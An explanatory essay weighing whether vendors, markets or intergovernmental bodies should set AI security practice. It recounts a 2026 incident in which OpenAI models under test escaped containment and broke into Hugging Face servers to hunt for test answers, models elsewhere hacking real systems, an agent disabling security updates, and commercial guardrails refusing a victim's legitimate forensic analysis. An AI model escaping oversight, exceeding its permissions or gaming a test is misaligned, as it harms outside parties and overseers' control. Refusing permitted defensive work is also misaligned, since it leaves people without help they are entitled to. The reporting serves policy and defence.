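# Who should set AI security practice: vendors, markets or intergovernmental bodies?

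## What AI security practice is, and who now claims to set it

AI security means protecting AI systems, and whatever they can reach, from theft, tampering, manipulation and hijacking. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, defines it as a subset of cybersecurity. AI security practice is what organisations do to provide this protection, including deciding who may copy a model, which accounts an AI agent can log in to, who watches the logs at weekends and whom to tell after a break-in.

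Few organisations work out their AI security practice alone, and three kinds of actor can guide them. Vendors of AI and AI security products publish advice and build their own rules into what they sell. Market forces shape practice less directly, through what buyers pay for, what courts punish and what insurers decline to cover. Intergovernmental bodies, such as the OECD, are organisations and standing groups through which several governments act. The question of which should lead is easily confused because people use "standard" for a company's blog post, a numbered ISO document and a rule enforced by fines.

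### What needs protecting, and from what

The most valuable asset is usually the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Attackers may also want to read or corrupt the training data. A deployed model also has a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its tone, rules and purpose, and an attacker who can override them has in effect changed the product.

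Agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, add much more to secure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national agencies co-wrote, lists an agent's parts as a language model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows, plus the permissions that let it act on other systems. If an agent can use a mailbox or a payment system, that system has to be secured too.

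The main threats are these:

- Model theft: an intruder or an employee copies the weights.
- Data poisoning: an attacker slips malicious material into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Model inversion: an attacker works back from a model's outputs to sensitive facts in its training data.
- Prompt injection: an attacker places text where the model will read it, in an email for example, and the model follows the attacker instead of its user.
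- Jailbreaking: a user words requests so that the model drops its safeguards.
- Privilege abuse: an attacker gets at systems through an agent that has more access than its task needs.
- Impersonation: an attacker steals the keys with which an agent logs in, and acts under its name.
- Misdirected behaviour: with no attacker present, an agent pursues its goal by means that nobody wanted, as when an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

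The agencies use an invented case to show why permissions matter so much. A company lets an agent handle procurement and, for convenience, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company checks those permissions only when the agent goes live. Other agents come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look normal. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy".

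Because of cases like that one, the agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task requires, never broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. They also concede that the security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature.

### Guidance, standard, audit, certificate, law

Guidance is published advice that nobody has to follow, and often nobody can check whether a reader has followed it. A standard is an agreed written specification against which somebody can check a product or an organisation. Readers can often tell the two apart by their verbs, because standards organisations write requirements with "shall" and guidelines with "should" or "may". *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warns that guidelines are not a compliance regime. Even so, a customer learns little from a company's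 compliance with a document that specifies how to measure a risk but not what level of risk is unacceptable.

A document called a standard may contain requirements or only guidance. ISO (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, as an International Standard on 14 October 2026, but the ISO abstract, reprinted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, describes the contents as guidance. ETSI's EN 304 223 is firmer. It contains baseline requirements under 13 principles, from design through to disposal, and has a companion specification on how to assess conformance.

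In an audit, someone examines evidence and reports the findings. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that without generally accepted standards, the word "audit" conveys neither the effort and scope of the work nor the qualifications of whoever did it. Certification adds a formal result, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue these certificates itself. Outside certification bodies issue them, and accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers.

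Only law binds everyone it covers. A standard can become binding if a statute or contract requires it, and ISO notes that laws or contracts already require certification in some industries.

Practice can also spread without an agreed document. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, describes how one company's habit becomes industry custom and occasionally a legal duty, as when the EU made social media companies' complaint procedures mandatory. Gupta's AI example is the model card, a public fact sheet about a model. Developers adopted model cards voluntarily, and each decides what to include. Meta described the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but not in the card for Llama 2.

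### Who is writing the advice

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write rules for their own conduct and, through their terms of use, for their customers. Security vendors sell products and services for protecting AI systems. A typical product is a guardrail, a filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. The two groups overlap. On 10 May 2026, VentureBeat reported, OpenAI launched a cybersecurity initiative called Daybreak, with Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among its partners.

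Companies also act through alliances, such as the established Cloud Security Alliance. The newer Open Secure AI Alliance, covered in Thurrott's *Nvidia, Microsoft, and Other Tech Companies Announce Open Secure AI Alliance*, started without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Non-profit projects such as OWASP publish security material that anyone may use. National agencies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), each belong to a single government and mostly advise.

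ISO and ETSI are formal standards bodies that work across borders. Governments take part in them, but neither is strictly intergovernmental, because ISO's members are national standards institutes, some of them private, and ETSI's include companies. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are the usual examples of strictly intergovernmental bodies. The G7, which issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, counts as a standing group of governments.

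Much "international" guidance comes from national agencies that sign the same document, not from an international body. For example, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States had signed the advice on agents above when CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. Joint signature makes a document more widely known and perhaps more careful, but it gives the agencies no new powers.

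These actors also draw on one another's work. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) traces EN 304 223 back to NCSC guidelines, which led to a British government code of practice, then an ETSI specification, and then a European Standard after consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. The standard's reference list includes documents from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia, as well as OWASP, NIST and the G7. Conformance does not depend on any of these documents, and citing a vendor does not mean that the vendor wrote the standard. But a reader who chose the standard to avoid vendors' advice will still find references to that advice.

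The actors work at very different speeds. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, so the document took about four years. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which advises security chiefs on the July incident described below, came out eleven days after the first public disclosure. Quick advice can be wrong, and the post-mortem was written a month before OpenAI released its technical findings.

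### Four jobs inside "setting practice"

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined security regimes in American industries from nuclear power to payment cards. They identified four elements that such a regime needs, and it helps to treat them as separate jobs.

Somebody must have the legal authority to run a security scheme, and the staff and expertise to do it. That capacity is easy to overlook. The US programme that approves cloud services for federal use fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved ones.

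Somebody must write the security requirements, and they can either prescribe a method, such as exactly how to encrypt a file, or name an outcome and leave the method open. Prescriptive rules are easier to check but encourage box-ticking. Outcome-based rules suit varied organisations, but an expert has to judge each plan. Both kinds become outdated. For example, the US government went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants.

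Somebody must verify that a practice is being followed, by inspection, audit, automated scanning or, most weakly, by accepting a signed statement. Verification can be weaker than it looks from outside. In tests, some of the scanning tools used for payment-card certification missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious security holes still got their certificates.

And somebody must enforce, through fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity.

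The table shows what each actor can ordinarily do in each of the last three jobs. A statute or contract can change any row.

| Actor | Writes requirements | Verifies | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | For themselves, and for customers through terms of use | Own staff, or reviewers they choose | On themselves; can also cut off a customer |
| Security vendors | Advice and product instructions | Test customers' systems for a fee | No power beyond the contract |
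| Industry alliances | Shared guidance, sometimes a certification scheme | Assessors, where a scheme exists | Can withdraw a certificate or membership |
| Non-profit projects (OWASP) | Open guidance | Usually nobody | Nobody |
| National agencies (NIST, NCSC) | Mostly guidance | Only with powers from national law | Only with powers from national law |
| Formal standards bodies (ISO, ETSI) | Standards | Leave it to outside certifiers | Leave it to contracts and law |
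| Intergovernmental bodies (OECD, ITU, G7) | Principles, codes, some technical standards | Mostly rely on reports from members or companies | Leave it to member governments |
| Buyers, courts, insurers | Contract terms, policy conditions, court rulings | Questionnaires, certificates, evidence at trial | Refuse to buy, award damages, decline cover |

No row is strong in every column. Developers know most about how their systems fail, so they have a good claim to help write requirements, but that expertise gives them no special claim to check their own compliance. A government may be able to fine a company but have no one who can read the company's logs. Who should set AI security practice may therefore depend on the job.

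### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and, without being told to, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

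Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise, and that staff shut the intruder out, called in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. When the company disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind the intrusion.

OpenAI named itself in a statement on 21 July. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems, and said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gave the dates. OpenAI's alert fired on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company notified Hugging Face and the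 public the next day.

The August account also dated the start of the events weeks earlier. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, after agent activity had knocked out an internal service, security staff opened an incident. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face, although OpenAI already had some of the knowledge needed to stop them.

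Safety rules that AI developers had written to stop attackers also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack against it. When its investigators fed the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines.

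Under self-regulation, the first of the three mechanisms, OpenAI had to do only what it had chosen to require of itself. It did a fair amount. It published a technical report, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding, and brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, which published their own findings on the models' behaviour. But OpenAI selected all three, one of them was a partner in Daybreak, and OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee was responsible for oversight. The industry certification scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch would have added a third-party audit, regular vulnerability scans, a duty to report incidents and the threat of losing the certificate, but only if OpenAI had joined.

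Market pressure would have had to come from somebody other than OpenAI's customers. The company reported no effect on their data or its products, so customers looking only to their own interests had little reason to leave. The damage was an externality, because it fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision. Hugging Face could in principle have sued, but it would have had to prove carelessness largely from records that OpenAI held. An insurer might have asked beforehand whether the test environment could contain such models, but only if OpenAI wanted cover for that risk and the insurer knew to ask. The two companies instead investigated together, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber capabilities.

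Government rules could have reached furthest, at least on paper. The national agencies' advice on agents had been public since 1 May, but nobody was obliged to follow it. Mitch and colleagues outline a compulsory regime for the United States, with inspections, quarterly risk reports, government penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), incident reporting, whistleblower protection and penalties up to suspension of operations. Whether that would have caught the signs in May depends on how the rules define "incident". If the term covers a model that reaches the internet against the rules but has hurt nobody outside, OpenAI would have owed a report about six weeks before the break-in. If it covers only harm to others, the first report would have been due in July, when Hugging Face already knew.

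ETSI's standard raises a similar doubt because it excludes academics who test systems they will never deploy. OpenAI is not a university, but the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the standard applies.

An intergovernmental body could settle such definitions for many countries at once, but it would still have needed American officials to do the inspecting. Their public response at the time was limited. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that the FBI declined to comment while others called for more transparency. The definitions matter to more than one company. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing.

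## The case for leaving it to the companies that build and secure AI

The case for company-set practice rests on four premises. Companies see attacks first, they have the expertise and run the systems, and they can change their practices in weeks. A developer also loses its own property if a thief copies its model weights, so it should hardly need a law to make it protect them.

Most people who argue this way still want governments to play some role, but some think companies make more progress on their own. When Google announced an industry coalition on AI security in July 2024, Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, presented the coalition's independence from government as a strength. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* quotes her: "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation". David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser and its former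 AI czar, makes the broader political case. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he credits "permissionless innovation" with winning the internet for America and wants government to deal with AI's risks "in a targeted way".

### Testing the four premises

The first premise is largely true. An attack usually leaves traces in a company's logs, which outsiders can't see. Uber uses a system that reconstructs the chain of causes behind an agent's actions in more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). In July, Hugging Face, not a regulator, spotted the intruder on its servers.

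But a company can see a warning and fail to act on it, as OpenAI did in May, or keep what it learns to itself. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, concedes in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) that organisations often investigate AI incidents internally and don't share the lessons. So the premise is a good reason to get evidence out of companies, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone what to do about it.

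The companies also have real expertise. Nvidia maintains Garak, a free scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in language models, and Microsoft offers PyRIT, a toolkit for identifying risks. But the experts disagree on large questions. Nvidia and Anthropic both employ very capable security people, yet they draw opposite conclusions about whether freely downloadable models help defenders more than attackers. A hospital or bank that defers to the experts still has to choose which of them to follow.

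Companies are clearly faster than formal standards bodies. A group of them published a draft scheme for reporting AI incidents two weeks after OpenAI named itself in the Hugging Face affair, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation, but he too acknowledges that political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

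Still, a draft changes nothing until somebody follows it, and a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. Governments can also move fast where they already have the legal power, whether or not they make the right decision. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the White House flagged a security vulnerability that summer and Anthropic disputed its severity. The dispute triggered export controls that forced two of the company's models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks.

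The property premise is the most attractive of the four because it doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and much of that value presumably depends on models that competitors cannot easily copy. A company in that position has a strong financial reason to guard its weights.

A developer has less reason to guard against harm to others. A thief who uses a stolen model to attack hospitals harms the hospitals more than the developer, whose security budget will tend to reflect only its own losses. A developer's interest in protecting its weights is not relevant to the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody stole OpenAI's weights, or to a company that gives its weights away. Competition weakens the incentive further, since security work takes money and time that a rival may spend on a better model. Amodei has himself warned of a race to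 the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and Karpf (2026) agrees on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an otherwise hostile reply.

The first two premises support giving companies a large part in writing requirements, and the premise about speed supports letting them go first. Only the premise about property bears on whether companies would enforce rules on themselves, and it applies much more strongly to theft than to accidents or misuse.

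### How companies write rules for themselves and each other

AI developers' own frameworks usually tie security to capability. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. If the model reaches the threshold, or the tests cannot rule that out, the developer has to apply stricter controls.

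Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its staff could not rule out that the model had reached their threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so they applied the third level of the company's own scale as a precaution. The controls included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the files are so large, the speed limit makes them take longer to steal, which gives security staff more time to notice. At every step, though, Anthropic both wrote the rule and judged whether it had met it.

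In the summer of 2023, Google published its Secure AI Framework, which encouraged other companies to review the security measures around their AI models and build automation into their defences. Axios noted that by 2024 many of the large companies had their own standards or were working on them, and that some firms had weaker security practices than others.

The Coalition for Secure AI was meant to close those gaps. Its founding members included Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and PayPal, and it operates under OASIS Open, an international consortium for standards and open-source work. It began with three jobs:

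- standards for the software supply chain of AI systems, meaning the outside code, data and models that go into them
- resources for measuring the risks of AI tools
- a framework to help defenders decide where to use AI in their own work

Members of the coalition, CoSAI, promised that each would follow the same rigorous standards, but the coalition publishes guidance, which members can ignore. CoSAI lists one co-chair from IBM and one from Anthropic on its technical steering committee. Its supply-chain group extends two existing frameworks to AI, including NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. In this case, at least, companies are adapting a government agency's work, so the contrast between industry and government is less sharp than Adkins's remark implies.

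### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched a second and much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 initial members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palantir and Hugging Face. Eight days after the launch, the alliance had more than 120 members.

Two events explain the timing. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in six days earlier, and Washington was arguing about open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released one, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), the US Treasury was threatening to sanction Chinese makers of such models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta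 and others had signed an open letter asking policymakers not to ban them.

The alliance's members argue that because attackers now use advanced AI, defenders need equally capable models that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. They warn that a closed model can fail or refuse when it is most needed, leaving everyone who depends on it stuck. They conclude that policymakers should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Their main evidence is that Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. The company used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions by an intruder, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*.

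That is good evidence for a narrower conclusion. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse, and an open model was one way to get one. Closed developers can also approve trusted defenders in advance, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face. An open model still has some advantages, because defenders don't have to apply for it and the victim's logs, which may contain many passwords, stay on the victim's own systems.

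The incident also doesn't show how much the same models help attackers. In a post Anthropic published the day the alliance launched, Amodei objected that open-weight models are very hard to fit with guardrails or monitor, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. He gave the example of a capable model that might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to deploy. NVIDIA answers that keeping weights closed doesn't stop determined attackers either. Both points can be true, and neither company quantifies how much open models help attackers compared with defenders.

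OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join the alliance. The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* gives Amodei's worry about misuse of open weights as Anthropic's reason, although the post itself discusses only the open letter and never names the alliance. All three companies belong to the Coalition for Secure AI and had joined Akrites, a joint effort to find and fix flaws in critical open-source software, which Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, so their absence does not show a refusal to cooperate on security. But without them, the alliance cannot directly inspect some of the most capable closed models, and two of the three had just disclosed attacks by their own models on outside systems.

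The launch announcement listed partners and tools and included a message for policymakers. It described no charter, board or voting rule, so an outsider could not tell who would settle a disagreement between, say, Nvidia and Hugging Face. On 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. The Stack reported that the foundation's "neutral governance" was supposed to speed up the work.

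The Linux Foundation is neutral only in some respects. It has ties to both camps, and in March it announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). It may well be fair between competing members, but by signing the open letter it had already taken a side on whether governments should restrict open weights.

Since the launch, members have mostly contributed software. Nvidia gave OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see, touch and do. Hugging Face has put forward Safetensors, a file format that lets people load model weights without the risk of running hidden code. Such contributions are useful whatever one thinks of the alliance's politics, because anyone can examine them, but someone has to do so. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, called the approach "a little bit fraught" and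 asked how anyone validates openly contributed code when volunteers do much of the work.

### SAFE, step by step

The alliance's most important document so far is a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of AI security incidents, look for recurring failures, and recommend controls. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other organizations wrote the first version, and the alliance opened it for comment on 4 August. A month later it was the only request for comments on the alliance's website (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*).

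Members would have to report an incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the timetable:

1. Notify the affected organisations as soon as possible.
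2. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, "when appropriate".
4. Provide an update on the repairs within 90 days.

Throughout, members would preserve the evidence, including the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. A company would have to report even if its model treated the target as a simulation.

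OpenAI is not a member, and the first two deadlines would have added little in July anyway, because it disclosed the incident within a day of making the connection. The near-miss rule might have mattered more, if it covers what OpenAI's staff saw in May, but someone there would still have had to recognise the event as reportable.

SAFE has no penalties, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". It also lacks a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report honestly, so a candid report might be used in a lawsuit against the company that filed it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies "want to share". That may be so, but agreeing to a draft is easy, and their willingness will be tested when a member has a humiliating incident that nobody else has noticed.

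The drafters take NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model, which weakens the case for leaving the job to industry because NASA is a government agency. The American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, which gives them a strong reason to come forward. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything it does, to a flight recorder. Airliners carry flight recorders because regulators require them. Companies could copy the form of the aviation system without the government's part in it, but they would leave out much of what makes it work.

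### Who gains from which advice

Members of the alliance recommend practices that tend to be good for their business. Nvidia sells chips, and every organisation that runs an open model on its own machines needs some. If Boitano's flight recorder is widely adopted, companies will also need harnesses that keep detailed records. Nvidia gives away a framework for building them, and free tools can draw users towards related products. Okta sells identity software, and it contributed a way to identify agents that builds on its own protocol. Amazon's Bedrock service sells both Anthropic's Claude and open-weight models, as the commentary site The State of AI points out, so any rule that removed models from the catalogue would reduce Amazon's sales.

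Closed-model companies also have a commercial interest in the policies they recommend. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models and earn nothing when a customer downloads a competitor's. Both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that closed-model labs stand to benefit from the extra scrutiny. In his post, Amodei asks for three measures: no powerful chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would lose customers under the first. The Linux Foundation asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation, which suits companies that build open models.

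Commercial interest does not fully explain the companies' positions. OpenAI and Google signed the letter in favour of open weights, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, even though that ban would protect Anthropic from competition more directly than any other measure.

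A customer choosing between these advisers can give more weight to what each says against its own interest. The Linux Foundation admits that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions can be hard to trace. Amodei concedes that open weights widen access and give customers more control. Both sides want models tested rigorously. Their stated disagreement is largely about whether a law should require that testing before release, which is a much narrower question than whether models should be open or closed.

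### The charge of regulatory capture

Since at least October 2025, when Anthropic was supporting a Californian law on AI transparency and whistleblowers, Sacks has accused the company of regulatory capture, in which firms bend rules to serve themselves. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks calling this "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming Anthropic for state rules that damage start-ups. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the criticism "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues.

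In June 2026 Anthropic expanded its proposals, suggesting that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, outlining legislation for frontier developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too.

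Testing, paperwork and lawyers cost a small company proportionally more than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A rule that treats open and closed models alike can also hurt open developers more. If a regulator finds a flaw after release, a closed developer can repair or withdraw its model, but an open developer cannot recall the copies, so it would need to be surer of its model before releasing it. Sacks adds that China will not wait, and he sees Kimi K3 as an example of what happens while Americans set up approval requirements.

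Anthropic's best answer to Sacks is that the rules can be designed to spare small firms. In his July post, Amodei speaks well of industry proposals that would test only the most capable models and exempt start-ups and academics. If a law did that, it would not apply to most of the small firms in Sacks's argument, and a penalty tied to global revenue would cost the largest companies most, including Anthropic. Anthropic's record in Massachusetts also supports its case. It endorsed a version of a state bill that included independent testing every six months and let the attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version with neither provision. Sacks had also said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) gives the more general reply that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

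This doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure. An exemption protects small firms only until their models become capable enough to matter, which is also when they start to compete with Anthropic. The best way to test the charge is to check each clause for who sets the threshold, who picks the testers, and whether a newcomer with a strong model could afford to pass. Lobbying against rules deserves the same suspicion, since companies that profit from open models also wrote to Washington.

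The capture argument also supports company-set practice less than Sacks needs it to. If AI developers are too self-interested to be trusted to advise on a law, they can hardly be trusted more to write their own rules alone, without having to persuade a legislator. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept this. In November 2025 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves (Fortune, 2026).

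Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, credits Amodei with moral concerns and welcomes the warning about commercial incentives. But he argues that those concerns cannot be aligned with Amodei's self-interest, so nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. In his first essay on the subject, published in September, Amodei compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to the way regulators oversee banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. By that measure, the Coalition for Secure AI and SAFE both fall short, since the most either could do to a member that ignored its advice is expel it.

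## The case for markets: buyers, liability and insurance

If voluntary schemes fail because vendors lose nothing by ignoring them, markets offer a remedy, since they can impose costs without new legislation. A vendor with poor security can lose a contract, owe damages to a victim or face a higher insurance premium.

The case for markets starts with the fact that buyers, companies liable for damages and insurers all lose money when a security control fails, while a committee member who recommended it loses nothing. Each of the three therefore has a reason to find out what works and stop paying for what doesn't. They can also try different approaches. One insurer can demand tight limits on an agent's permissions while another demands round-the-clock monitoring, and after a few years their claims records will help show which requirement prevented more break-ins. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation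 by Insurance Work?*, counts this kind of experimentation among the main attractions of market solutions for AI, along with insurers' ability to revise their prices and requirements as they learn.

### From a loss to a changed practice

Buyers can demand better security before they have an incident themselves. Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent leaks order histories after a prompt injection. A competitor hears about it and requires in its next contract that the vendor pay outsiders to test the agent for prompt injection every quarter and report any incident within days. Other retailers copy the terms. A vendor that wants their business pays for each test once and shows the results to all of them.

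Pressure from buyers works best when the buyer is also the likely victim. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that competition and reputation already discipline companies that harm their own customers, so the threat of a lawsuit adds less in those cases. It also finds that sellers tend to take less care when customers are less able to judge a product's safety. A large bank can refuse to sign until the vendor answers its questions, but a dental practice buying the same chatbot mostly has to accept the terms offered.

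Courts act after the harm, when a victim sues and collects damages by showing that a company owed a duty of care and failed in it. Other companies' lawyers read the judgment and tell their clients what to change. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes how a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, because the airline was responsible for the information on its own website. A company that knows of that ruling is unlikely to count on blaming its chatbot. Courts can also apply the test of reasonable care without a list of approved controls, and they can expect more of companies as better tools become common.

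Many legal scholars think that the opacity of AI decisions will usually make negligence infeasible to prove, according to an abstract by Mark Geistfeld that LexBlog reprints. Those scholars favour strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, though Geistfeld argues that the mainstream theory is biased towards that answer. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes strict liability for only some AI harms. Courts have also had few chances so far to decide what counts as reasonable AI security. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in a database RAND examined concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models.

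Insurance turns a possible future loss into a yearly premium. An insurer sees claims from many customers, works out which habits precede them, and responds by charging more, requiring a control or refusing cover. Managers may ignore a small chance of a ruinous breach, but they'll notice a quote that drops by a third if two people have to approve an agent's payments. Insurers also make 90 per cent of all payments to victims in injury and negligence cases, by one estimate that Trout cites.

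The historical precedents are attractive. Fortune (2025) reports three cited by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer in response to devastating house fires, UL Labs emerged from the insurance industry to test electrical appliances, and car insurers built crash-test standards. Trout explains that insurers, and not drivers, built the crash-test standards because a few large companies could agree to fund a research institute, which hundreds of millions of drivers could hardly have organised.

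The fire precedent is not purely private, however. Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that the fire codes of the NFPA, a private American body, carry force because state fire marshals adopt them into law.

Certification lets many buyers rely on one inspection. A vendor that loses a sale because the customer could not judge its security can pay an outside firm to check the product against a standard, fix the problems the firm finds, and put the certificate in its sales material. Its competitors then have to explain why they have none. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, presents the certificate as a structured way for buyers to assess whether a vendor has tested and managed the risks.

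### A control that isn't worth buying

All four channels depend on losses falling on someone with purchasing power, legal standing or insurance to sell, but the people who bear them often have none of these.

Suppose a control costs a firm $0.5 million a year and cuts its chance of a breach that year by ten percentage points. A breach would cost the firm $2 million and other people $18 million.

| | Loss from a breach | Expected saving from the control | Cost of the control | Net result |
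|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $2 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | Loses $0.3 million |
| Everyone, including the firm | $20 million | $2 million | $0.5 million | Gain $1.5 million |

Not buying the control is the right financial decision for the firm. The firm understands the risk, so guidance and training would not change its decision. The other $18 million is an externality, which the firm has no financial reason to count.

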